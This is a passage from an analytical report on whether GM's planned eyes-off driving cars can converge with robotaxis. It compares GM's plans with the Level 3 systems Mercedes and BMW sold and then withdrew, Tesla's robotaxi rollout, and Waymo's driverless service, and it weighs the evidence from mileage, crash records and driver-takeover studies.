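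GM would also need remote assistance staff, since an owner may be in a meeting when her car gets stuck behind a delivery van. OnStar already connects drivers to live advisers, but advising a stuck car on how to proceed is a different job from answering a driver's questions. Once its cars could run errands on their own, GM would have much less to add before they could carry passengers, but errands come last in its plan.

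### What customers' miles can teach the software

Haq writes that a small autonomous fleet might collect a few million miles a year, while a large carmaker can collect the same number much faster through its customers. He calls the result a "feedback loop", in which more driving produces better software.

The argument works best for rare events. If something happens once in ten million miles of highway driving, GM's test vehicles would more likely than not have missed it in their five million miles. Super Cruise customers would have encountered it about 120 times in their 1.2 billion miles, including in places where GM has never sent a test vehicle.

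An encounter with a road hazard is useful to GM only if the car records it and sends the record back. Suppose a mattress falls off a truck in front of a Super Cruise car, and the driver grabs the wheel and swerves. If the car sent back only its mileage, engineers would learn nothing about the event. From even a short record of speed, steering and braking, they could tell that something had happened there. With a few seconds of video, they could rebuild the scene in the simulator and try different positions for the mattress.

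GM hasn't given much detail about what its customers' cars upload. *Building trust in eyes-off driving at GM* (Harber, 2026) lists three sources of data: cars already on sale, which can supply "massive real-world fleet telemetry"; the development fleet, which captures precise sensor data; and simulation. Telemetry, which is data a machine sends back from a distance, could be anything from a few numbers to video clips. Sending full recordings from several cameras on hundreds of thousands of cars would be expensive, so GM probably collects selected moments at most.

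The sensors are different too. Software that will drive with lidar has to be trained on lidar data of things like mattresses, cyclists and wet roads, and Super Cruise cars can't collect that data. GM seems to know this, since it runs hundreds of separate data-collection vehicles with the sensors it plans to sell. Haq says that hands-off driving and higher levels of automation can share "a subset" of sensors, computers and software. GM can still learn a good deal from customers' cars about how people merge, how fast they take bends, and where road layouts have changed.

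Super Cruise also drives mostly on the easier roads, so a billion more highway miles would do little to prepare it for cities. Cruise's five million miles are more relevant there, but Cruise collected them in a different car with different sensors, and by Haq's own estimate, a small robotaxi fleet could match that total in a year or two.

GM has a head start in discovering what can go wrong on highways, but its lead is much smaller on city streets, where GM would need it most to catch up with a robotaxi company. At GM Forward 2026, Anderson said that smaller companies "can't match GM's data", but he was talking mainly about using AI to design and engineer cars, which draws on decades of GM's test results.

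### What customers' miles can prove about safety

In October 2025, GM said that customers had driven more than 700 million miles with Super Cruise, with "zero reported crashes attributed to the system". This is good evidence that people can use Super Cruise safely, but much weaker evidence that the car could have driven safely without them.

Suppose that Super Cruise makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and that an attentive driver corrects it every time. Over 700 million miles, the system would make 70,000 dangerous mistakes without a crash. Without a driver, the same system would be unusable. The real rate may be far lower, but a crash count doesn't measure it, because the driver's job is to stop mistakes from turning into crashes.

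GM's wording also leaves room for doubt, because a crash counts only if someone reports it and attributes it to the system. If a Super Cruise car drifts and its driver fails to correct it, an investigator might reasonably blame the driver, who was responsible for watching the road.

Supervised miles could become better evidence if GM published how often drivers took over and why. Engineers could recreate each takeover in simulation and estimate how many would have ended in a crash if the driver hadn't intervened. This would be easier with the development vehicles, whose test drivers can report what worried them, than with customers' cars, because customers also take over for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to stop for coffee.

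Even a perfect analysis of Super Cruise would not prove that GM's 2028 system is safe, because the 2028 car will have new sensors and a new computer, and it will drive while its owner is reading. The evidence has to come from tests of the new system, and proving that a car is safe with nobody watching can take a great many miles, as Waymo's record shows.

### Doubts about delivery

Some observers liked what GM showed in October 2026 but doubt that the company will deliver it. Paul Waatti, director of industry analysis at the research firm AutoPacific, told Feder that GM's historical weakness has been execution. GM has not said what the system will cost, and nobody can buy it until 2028 at the earliest. GM may have competitors by then, since Abuelsamid says that a whole group of companies is aiming for the same year.

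GM says it is being careful. John Kaychi, who leads the product team for eyes-off driving and previously worked at the robotaxi company Zoox, told Harber that "true autonomy isn't here yet". GM plans to release the system one domain at a time and to validate each new capability in real conditions before moving to the next. It cites Super Cruise as proof that this approach works. GM started with limited hands-free driving and has extended it to 23 models, and it says no crash has been attributable to the system.

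Introducing a dangerous technology gradually is sensible, and Cruise's history gives GM good reason to prefer it. Customers will also get something useful at each stage, even if GM never reaches the last one. But the critics are right that it is hard to hold GM to a gradual plan without dates, because GM could be years late with city streets and still say it was on course.

Validating the system one domain at a time also doesn't remove the need to show that it works with nobody in the car to take over. If GM validates a stretch of highway on the assumption that the owner can take over, it will have to validate that stretch again before the car can drive it empty.

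## Mercedes-Benz and BMW: eyes-off cars already sold to the public

Mercedes-Benz began selling an eyes-off system in Germany in May 2022, six years before GM's planned launch, and BMW followed in 2024. Both systems worked as promised, and owners could legally watch a film on the motorway while the car drove. But few people bought them, and by late 2026 both companies had dropped them from their new flagship sedans and gone back to hands-off systems.

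### What buyers got

Mercedes offered its system, Drive Pilot, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. Orders opened in Germany on 17 May 2022, at 5,000 euros plus tax for the S-Class, according to Auto-Medienportal's *Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot* (2022). The car could drive itself only in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). In early 2025 Mercedes raised the limit to 95 km/h (59 mph) across the whole Autobahn network. The change was a software update and required no new parts, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Support speed of up to 95 km/h on German motorways* (2024).

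American sales began in December 2023, only in California and Nevada, according to Jones (2024) in *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S.* The higher speed never reached the United States. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Mercedes temporarily scraps its Level 3 'eyes-off' driving feature* that the system also needed clear lane markings, daylight, dry weather and a vehicle ahead to follow.

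BMW began fitting its Personal Pilot L3 to the 7 Series in March 2024. Unlike Drive Pilot, it worked in the dark. It was limited to 60 km/h and, according to BMWBLOG, did not work in rain, in construction zones or below 3°C.

| | Drive Pilot, Germany | Drive Pilot, United States | Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Autobahn network | Some freeways in California and Nevada | German motorways |
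| Top speed | 60 km/h, then 95 km/h | Under 40 mph | 60 km/h |
| Light and weather | Day, dry | Day, dry | Day or night, dry, above 3°C |
| Price | From 5,950 euros with tax | $2,500 a year | 6,000 euros with tax at launch |

BMW almost certainly never offered its Level 3 system in the United States, although Chilton writes that it did, like Mercedes. BMW's launch announcement of November 2023 describes the system as "offered exclusively in Germany" (BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*). In January 2026, Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, still called Mercedes's Drive Pilot the only Level 3 system that had been available in America, and BMW confirmed two months later that it was dropping its own.

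### How few people bought it

According to California records for April 2024, which Jones obtained, dealers in the state had 65 cars with Drive Pilot for sale and had sold one. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025) told dealers to update the system on 114 cars. That number suggests a very small American fleet, though it isn't a sales total, since it may include unsold cars and leave out others. Neither company appears to have published German sales figures.

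Drive Pilot was on sale in two states in October 2025, but it had made so little impression that Axios wrote that month that no major carmaker had commercialized technology that let owners legally travel "from place to place" without watching the road. That wording is partly fair, because Drive Pilot works only in slow daytime traffic and will rarely cover a whole trip.

The American price of Drive Pilot looks high per hour of use. If a commuter in Los Angeles could use the system for ten minutes each way on half of her 230 working days, she would get about 38 hours a year for her $2,500, or about $65 for each hour she could look away from the road.

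Hands-off systems did much better. BMW's Highway Assistant works at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) but requires the driver to watch the road. Drivers had covered nearly 125 million miles with it by June 2026, according to *The Ultimate Self-Driving Machine* (Padeanu, 2026).

### Why the makers withdrew

Mercedes announced in January 2026 that the facelifted S-Class would not have Drive Pilot, and called this a pause. Its spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the system didn't offer customers much benefit and that a better one would follow in two or three years. Hawkins also reports high production costs and trouble with suppliers, including a lidar maker whose contract Mercedes ended in 2024. Mercedes told WardsAuto that certifying such a system state by state in the US was complex.

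In February, buyers in Germany could still order both companies' systems on the outgoing models, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop Drive Pilot from the facelifted EQS as well. Mercedes does not seem to have confirmed this, so the EQS is the only car on which the system might have remained available through the year.

BMW was more definite. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low for BMW to make a profit, and that "we no longer have a level 3 offer". He did not rule out bringing it back if the business case improved. BMW's position had not changed by late November, when *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported that development was continuing.

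Companies would rather blame weak demand than admit a technical problem. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that demand and profit were only part of the reason, and that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the problem of handing the car back to its driver. But the commercial explanation is plausible even without a hidden fault. BMW's newest hands-off system costs 1,450 euros on the iX3, less than a third of the price of Personal Pilot L3, and has a top speed more than twice as high, so most buyers would get more out of it.

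Sales in Germany show weak demand for eyes-off driving in traffic jams, but they are much less useful for judging demand at 70 mph, because neither company has sold eyes-off driving at that speed.

Legal liability also gave the makers a reason to limit where and when their systems could be used. In March 2022 Mercedes said it would accept liability if an S-Class crashed while Drive Pilot was driving, AutoSpies reported. S&P Global links both systems' low speeds and strict conditions to the maker's liability, since every extra road or type of weather adds crashes the maker might have to pay for.

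### How the car hands back control

Suppose the Los Angeles commuter is watching a film at 35 mph when it starts to rain. Drive Pilot has to return the car to her, and Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) describes how:

1. A display pulses red, a warning interrupts the film, and a sound or vibration reinforces it. The system keeps driving.
2. She has at most ten seconds to respond, according to Self Drive News' *A system for conditionally automated driving can be ordered for S-Class*. She can take over by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a button.
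3. If she does nothing, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It can still brake or steer to avoid a crash on the way.
4. Once stopped, it places an emergency call and unlocks the doors so that rescuers can reach her.

BMW's system also gives visual and audible signals, and stops the car if the driver doesn't respond. In the Mercedes, a camera continuously checks that the driver could take over. The driver may read, but if she falls asleep, the system warns her and then starts the handover.

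The driver might not take over until those ten seconds are up, and in that time a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h, or 313 metres at 70 mph. A map can show a tunnel several kilometres ahead, but a mattress on the road may come into view only three or four seconds before the car reaches it, so the car has to avoid it without the driver's help.

Ten seconds is enough for most people to take the wheel. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) had 26 people use an automated car in a simulator and take back control when prompted, with no emergency. When they had been watching the system, the median time was about four and a half seconds. When they had been reading a magazine, the median was about six seconds and the slowest response took about 21. A car at 70 mph travels more than 600 metres in that time. An urgent alarm would probably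 have shortened the longest times, but a system designed around the median driver would have given some of these people too little time.

Drivers who take back the wheel may also drive poorly at first. In *Transition to manual*, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that people in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane after the automation switched off. At 70 mph, the car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Hawkins describes similar risks, such as drivers braking too hard or overcorrecting the steering because they have lost track of the traffic.

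People may behave differently in a real car, where a mistake could kill them. Still, both studies suggest that the handover to the driver should worry GM more than it did Mercedes and BMW, because a driver who steers unsteadily has far less room for error at 70 mph than at 37 mph in a traffic jam.

According to Hawkins, Waymo and Cruise considered Level 3 too dangerous and preferred to remove the driver completely. GM, which owned Cruise at the time, now plans to sell a Level 3 system.

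### Whether a car that can stop itself is almost driverless

One could object that Drive Pilot already did most of what a driverless car has to do. Mercedes says the system never relies on the driver to handle an urgent hazard, even after it has asked her to take over. The car has duplicate steering, braking and power supplies, plus backup computers and communication networks. If the driver has a heart attack, the car still stops. On this view, the driver is there for convenience, so that the trip can continue, and GM would need only modest improvements to do without her.

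The objection is right about emergencies, which are the hardest situations to hand to a distracted person. If the car handles them alone, the remaining handovers are mostly slow and predictable. The hardware also carries over to driverless cars. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes regards duplicate steering, braking and power as the main additions its latest hands-off system needs to reach Level 3, and a driverless car needs those too.

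However, Mercedes designed the automatic stop for the rare driver who fails to respond. A car with nobody aboard would have to stop every time the system needed a driver to take over. If rain began over Los Angeles, a thousand empty cars with this system would all stop on the freeway at about the same time, whereas owners in their cars would take over and keep driving.

Where the cars stopped would also matter. Mercedes leaves it to the driver to steer onto the shoulder, and describes the car's own response only as a controlled stop. A stationary car with flashing lights is a nuisance in a traffic jam, but it could cause a fatal crash in a lane where traffic is moving at 70 mph.

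Some handovers also leave the driver with tasks that a robotaxi must do itself, such as making way for emergency vehicles. When Drive Pilot's microphones and cameras detect an emergency vehicle approaching, the system returns control to the driver until the vehicle has passed. Cruise's robotaxis drew complaints in San Francisco for getting in the way of emergency crews.

Mercedes and BMW did not sell their eyes-off cars for driverless trips, so their sale is not evidence that either car could have finished ordinary trips without its driver.

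Mercedes's later plans give some support to Anderson's idea that personal cars and robotaxis can converge. The company is testing a prototype robotaxi based on the S-Class in Abu Dhabi, and Mercedes-Benz's *Autonomous Driving* lists approval to test Level 4 driving in Beijing for privately owned cars. The same model of car may well serve both purposes. But Mercedes is developing driverless technology alongside its systems for drivers, with partners such as NVIDIA and Momenta, rather than first extending Drive Pilot from the Autobahn to every street.

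### What GM would have to do better

GM's answer to weak demand is eyes-off driving at highway speed and on far more roads. The woman who commutes from Ann Arbor to Detroit drives about forty miles of highway each way. If she could look away for all of it at 60 mph, she would gain about 300 hours a year. At Mercedes's American price, she would pay about $8 an hour, compared with $65 for the commuter in Los Angeles. Snow and roadworks would reduce her hours, but the feature would still be worth far more to her than to the Los Angeles commuter.

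GM may find it hard to charge that much, since Super Cruise costs about $40 a month, according to Axios, less than a fifth of what Mercedes charged for Drive Pilot. S&P Global expects Level 3 to remain a small niche through 2030 while hands-off systems grow much faster, though it thinks cheaper sensors and better computing will make the next generation of Level 3 more viable than the first. GM will also face competition from Mercedes, which is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph and plans to sell a hands-off system in America from spring 2027 that works at up to 85 mph, according to DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

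Higher speed also makes the engineering harder. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs about three times the distance to brake from 70 mph as from 40, and its sensors must detect obstacles much further away. Stopping in the lane on a fast road is too dangerous to be a routine response, so GM has a strong reason to build a car that can reach the shoulder or an exit by itself. In that respect, the version of eyes-off driving customers are most likely to buy would also bring GM closer to a robotaxi.

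GM could use its first eyes-off cars to find out how close they are to working without a driver. Each time a car alerts the driver to take over, its software could record what it would have done if the driver had not responded, and engineers could run that plan in simulation. If almost all the plans ended with the car continuing its trip or parking somewhere safe, GM would have evidence that it could begin to do without the driver. If many ended with the car stopped in traffic, expanding where the system works would only add places where cars could get stuck.

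## Tesla: using one driving system for owners' cars and robotaxis

Tesla has come closer than any other carmaker to doing what GM says its cars will be able to do. It developed driving software in cars that customers own, and in June 2025 it opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, using the same model of car and closely related software. By December 2026 it was carrying passengers in six metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. But Tesla ran those taxis itself, and no customer's car appears to have joined the service.

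### Ten years from the promise to the service

In July 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, published a plan to let owners add their cars to a shared fleet by tapping a button in an app, and earn money while at work or on holiday. Sterling Anderson, who now makes a similar claim for GM, ran Tesla's Autopilot programme at the time. In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

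Customers got Full Self-Driving (FSD), a hands-off (Level 2) system that drives on highways and city streets while the driver watches the road. Tesla now calls it FSD (Supervised), and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states in a footnote that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous". But The Information reported that a Tesla executive told analysts on an earnings call in late 2024, "All our vehicles today are Robotaxis."

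In January 2025 Musk announced that FSD would run unsupervised in Austin by June, according to Fortune (2025). The service opened in June with 10 to 12 Model Ys, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. But a Tesla employee sat in the passenger seat of each car as a safety monitor. By the July earnings call the taxis had driven only a little over 7,000 miles, according to *Earnings call transcript* (2025). In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla offered rides with an employee in the driver's seat.

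Musk set new targets in October 2025, which VectorShift lists in its summary of that quarter's earnings call. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said on a July 2026 call that the first cars without a monitor had started operating in Austin around the end of 2025 (AllMind, 2026). Outsiders took longer to be convinced, and an August 2026 headline still read *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

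| Date | Tesla's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Unsupervised driving in Austin by June 2025 | Rides with a monitor from June; the first without one around the end of the year |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | The first such cars around then; apparently the whole Austin fleet by August 2026 |
| October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Seven by July 2026, one of them with safety drivers |
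| October 2026 | Customers' cars driving unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Tesla did remove the safety monitors from its Austin taxis, but months later than forecast. Nearly a year after its deadline for reaching eight to ten metropolitan areas, it still appears to be in only seven. It has done much worse on its promise to owners. Dow (2026) writes in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that for a decade Tesla's standard answer about when it would keep that promise was "end of next year", and that in October 2026 the answer became the middle of next year.

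### The service in December 2026

Tesla's July 2026 update listed its robotaxis as running unsupervised in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and with safety drivers in the Bay Area. On 3 September Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin. It has since started service in Dallas, and Tesla set 10 December as its start date in Miami, with Las Vegas and Arizona next.

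Outsiders have had trouble counting the fleet. In late August, Lambert's *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (2026) put it at about two dozen cars, which was almost certainly too low. Tesla reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and a million on 3 September, according to Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). To add that many miles, two dozen cars would each have had to drive about 600 miles a day, which would take all 24 hours at 25 mph.

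Kothari reports that the total was more than 1,300 vehicles by early December. That figure comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that relies on public data and riders' sightings. Tesla says it has over 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), but some may not be carrying passengers yet. Neither figure is a count of the cars that run with nobody in the front seats.

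Tesla's mileage is unclear too. On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles without saying whether that included miles with a safety driver. Its unsupervised total had been nearly 2 million at the end of September. A fleet of 1,300 taxis averaging 150 miles a day could add the other 8 million in about six weeks, so all 10 million could be driverless. But the Bay Area cars had passed a million miles with a driver by October 2025, and the total may well include those miles. Tesla publishes a chart of its paid miles but does not appear to publish a count of rides.

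The service is still small. In October, 34 cars covered an enlarged zone in Houston, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026). That same week, Musk celebrated passing Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, in weekly miles driven in Austin. Nationally, Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, according to Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026).

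### What Tesla added to make a taxi

Tesla owners can switch on FSD on almost any American road, but the company's robotaxis operate only inside zones that Tesla sets. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), most of these zones covered small parts of their cities in October 2026, and the robotaxis kept to slower routes and avoided districts that were harder to drive in.

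Musk explained the caution at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. Before Tesla widens a zone, it has to confirm that the cars can handle any especially dangerous junction or complicated railway crossing in it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026). Because nobody is in the car to take the wheel, a single crossing that the cars can't handle can keep Tesla from serving the streets beyond it.

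Tesla's customers got Autopilot for highways in 2015 and a system for city streets about five years later. Its taxis, by contrast, began on city streets and mostly stayed off highways. In September 2026, a Cybercab rider in Austin reported that a 10-minute trip had taken 70 minutes because the car couldn't use the highway (Lambert, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, 2026). Tesla presumably keeps its taxis off highways because an empty car that stops in fast traffic is dangerous.

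Tesla also needs staff to run its robotaxis. For about the first six months, it paid someone to ride in every Austin taxi, but it now needs fewer staff to start in a new place. It launched unsupervised rides in three Florida cities in July 2026, and Elluswamy said each new city was taking less effort. Preparation still includes test driving, permits and training for local fire and police crews.

Musk said that when a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla's remote staff connect to it and drive it like a radio-controlled car, rather than only advising it. This works only while control is limited to a small group of trained people, and he said it would be dangerous to give everyone on the internet access.

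The taxis run different software as well. In July they ran early builds of version 15, while owners' cars still ran version 14. Elluswamy said Tesla had merged about 40% of the planned improvements into those builds. It is fair to call this one system, because all the cars will eventually use the same version 15 models. But the taxis get new software first, and they use it on streets Tesla has chosen, with staff on call.

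A robotaxi service also needs cleaning and infrastructure, which a software update can't provide. Musk told shareholders that "the taxi life is a hard life" and that passengers leave every kind of bodily fluid on the seats. Pappas (2026) writes in *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* that Tesla has had to look for new ways to keep its cabins clean without a driver to watch passengers. Tesla's finance chief said in July that the company was also spending on infrastructure to let the taxi service grow.

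### Why owners' cars are still waiting

In October 2026 Elluswamy said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Owners would get it by adding their cars to the Tesla-managed robotaxi fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only where Tesla's taxis already do. A Tesla owner in Ann Arbor would not get it, because Tesla has no robotaxis in Michigan. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that the first cars will be Model Ys and that Tesla has not explained what owners would earn or who would insure the cars. At the December meeting Musk described the scheme as a cross between Uber and Airbnb, but gave no start date.

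Tesla designed the Cybercab as a taxi, but its terms restrict buyers to private use within set areas, and the car will not run without a $299 monthly subscription, according to Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*. Tesla began taking invitation-only orders in November at $29,990, and Musk promised to sell "a few" in December. Tesla had not finished the software that an owner needs to free a stuck car, though Musk expected it within a week or two. Companies may hire out Cybercabs before private owners do, because Tesla started looking for buyers of whole fleets in September, as Dow reported in *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales* (2026).

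Many older Teslas may never qualify. Musk told investors in October 2025 that millions of Teslas on the road would become fully self-driving "with a software update", according to CapEdge's *TSLA* (2025). Roughly 4 million Teslas have the Hardware 3 computer. In December 2026 Musk said that a fault in its chip leaves it with an eighth of the newer computer's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Tesla gives these cars a "lite" version of FSD. Shareholders asked in October whether Tesla would upgrade the cars, and it did not answer, according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026).

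An owner who bought one of these cars expecting it to earn fares has good reason to be angry. The delay itself is easier to defend, because Tesla can inspect its own taxis every night, keep their cameras clean and take them out of service when a sensor fails, but it can't count on customers to do the same. A dirty camera matters far more when the car is carrying a passenger with nobody in the driver's seat.

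### The crash record

Elluswamy said in July 2026 that the taxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". He said any reports concerned other road users hitting a stationary Tesla. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles. An average driver would have nearly an even chance of covering 380,000 miles without one.

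Musk said in December that he knew of zero injuries. If that covers all 10 million miles, it compares well with the average American driver, who would have had about five crashes that injured someone over that distance, or one every 2 million miles. But some of Tesla's miles may have had an employee at the wheel, the taxis have mostly driven on slow, familiar streets, and the statement comes from the company. Ten million miles is also too few to show much about deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each person killed.

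Federal filings don't yet settle the matter. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. By early 2026 Tesla had reported more than a dozen in Austin, over what was probably less than a million miles, while monitors were still riding in the cars. Elluswamy's figure excludes those miles. The filings include low-speed collisions that a human driver might never report, so the rate is not directly comparable with the police figures. Tesla has also asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of the crashes, which prevents outsiders from checking who was at fault. Tesla gives its mileage as occasional national totals, so nobody else can calculate a crash rate for one city or for driverless cars alone.

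In October 2025, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into reports that cars using the customer version of FSD had run red lights and entered the wrong lane. In 2026 it sent Tesla 21 questions about how the company had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, with answers due on 30 October, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026).

Tesla has a strong incentive to be careful. Musk told analysts that if a robotaxi injured even one person, the injury would make headlines worldwide and regulators would "immediately clamp down", and Cruise's history suggests he is right.

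### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar

Tesla's taxis use cameras but no lidar or radar. Elluswamy told investors that "so-called experts" had always insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps, and that the taxi service had proved them wrong. Cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to fit the same set to every car it sells. Each customer's car can then supply training data that suits the taxis, and in principle it could become a taxi itself.

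Musk also argues that extra sensors can give conflicting readings, and the software must then choose between them. Cruise's crash in October 2023 partly supports this, because the car misread the collision from its lidar data while a camera had the injured woman's legs in view.

Critics reply that cameras all fail in the same conditions, so a second camera is a poor backup for the first. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Each of those cars had a person responsible for watching the road, while a driverless taxi would have only its cameras.

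The taxis' record weakens the claim that a driverless car must have lidar. Tesla has carried paying passengers with cameras alone for long enough that it is no longer reasonable to dismiss camera-only driving. But it has done so in Texas and Florida, inside zones it chose and mostly away from fast roads. Tesla has not yet tested whether cameras are enough at 70 mph in a Michigan winter with no one in the driver's seat.

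### What carries over to GM

Tesla's sales support Anderson's argument about money. FSD had 1.74 million active users in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, and more than three-quarters of new Teslas delivered in North America came with a subscription, 苏 reports. In July, about 45% of nearly 1.5 million paying customers were subscribers, and the rest had bought FSD outright. At $99 a month, those subscribers would bring in about $800 million a year, twice what GM expects from Super Cruise. FSD works on city streets, so its sales are also the best evidence yet that owners will pay for automation there, even when they have to watch the road. The subscriptions wouldn't cover all of Tesla's research and development, which cost $2.76 billion in the third quarter alone and included robots and chips as well as cars.

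GM should expect less help from its customers' miles than Tesla got. By October 2025, Tesla owners had driven about 6 billion miles with FSD on every type of road, yet Tesla still had a monitor in its Austin taxis. GM's customers have driven 1.2 billion miles with Super Cruise, mostly on easier roads. A Tesla customer's Model Y also has essentially the same cameras as a Model Y taxi, while Super Cruise cars lack the lidar that GM will use in 2028. If Tesla's miles weren't enough to let it skip the monitors and small zones, GM's won't be either.

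GM's choice of sensors should serve it better than Tesla's, especially once nobody is at the wheel. But lidar's cost is harder to absorb in a cheap car than in an Escalade, and GM wants eyes-off driving in its best-selling models too. Tesla sold millions of cars with Hardware 3 as future robotaxis before it knew what computer a robotaxi would need. GM has so far avoided promising that its 2028 cars will ever drive empty, and it would be wise not to promise this until it has run the finished software on the same hardware.

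A bigger difficulty is that GM plans to start on highways, because its customers want automation there, whereas Tesla ran its taxi service without highways and added them late. Several years of eyes-off highway driving could therefore make GM very good at highways but leave it with little experience of the slow city streets where most taxi rides begin and end.

Tesla also removed the driver from its own taxis before it let any owner's car drive without one, whereas Anderson expects the personal car to mature before the taxi. Tesla's order has a practical advantage, because a company that runs the taxis can start with a dozen cars on a few streets, put an employee in each, and pull them all off the road the same afternoon if something goes wrong. GM closed the business that gave it this control. It could regain some of it with its development vehicles or a partner's fleet, but otherwise the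 first GM cars to drive with nobody aboard would belong to customers.

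## Waymo: driverless taxis first

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has worked in the opposite order to GM. It first removed the driver on a limited set of city streets, then added more streets, more cities and eventually freeways. By late 2026 it ran by far the largest robotaxi service in the United States, but it had nothing to sell to private buyers. In November it took its robotaxis off freeways, where GM plans to start.

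### Starting small and widening

A company that picks its own streets can map and test every junction in a 50-square-mile area and avoid the ones its cars can't handle. Its cars have to reach safety by themselves from the first driverless ride, so every street the company adds later must be one they can drive with nobody aboard. This approach is expensive early on, as GM knows from Cruise, and it doesn't serve people who live outside the area.

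Waymo opens a city in stages. At first an employee sits behind the wheel. Waymo then carries only its own staff, without a driver, before admitting people from a waiting list and finally letting anyone book a ride. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to carry staff without a driver in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By 2 September it was gradually admitting the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo admitted its first public riders in February and opened the service to everyone in August.

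Waymo's newer service areas tend to be smaller. Its service areas ranged from about 50 square miles in Dallas and Houston to about 350 in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

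In February 2023, Waymo (2023) announced that its cars had driven their first million miles without a human driver. In the spring of 2026, they were covering that distance about every two days.

### The service in late 2026

Waymo told CNN in November that it had 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The same week, Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, perhaps because he included places not yet open to the public. Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles that month, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

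Waymo does not appear to have published a national ride count since June, when it was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports newer figures for California, where Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. In November 2025, Waymo put the monthly total for the Bay Area and Los Angeles County at just over a million, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

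Bloomberg estimated that about 2,100 of Waymo's cars were in those two areas, so each gave roughly 24 rides a day. If the cars in other states were equally busy, Waymo was giving about 620,000 rides a week nationally. The true number is probably somewhat lower, because Waymo is new to many of the other cities.

Waymo's California cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, Hubbard writes. A taxi has to travel to its next customer and back to its depot. A private car working as a taxi would also have to return to its owner. If the Ann Arbor commuter sent her Escalade to work in Detroit on a Saturday, it would drive about eighty miles empty getting there and back, plus any empty miles between fares.

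### What runs behind each car

Like a car with Super Cruise, a Waymo car relies on a detailed stored map. Waymo has to make the map before it starts service in an area and correct it as roads change. Map errors can be dangerous, as Cruise's crash in October 2023 showed.

If the car encounters something it can't interpret, it can request advice from remote assistance staff. Waymo says an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice.

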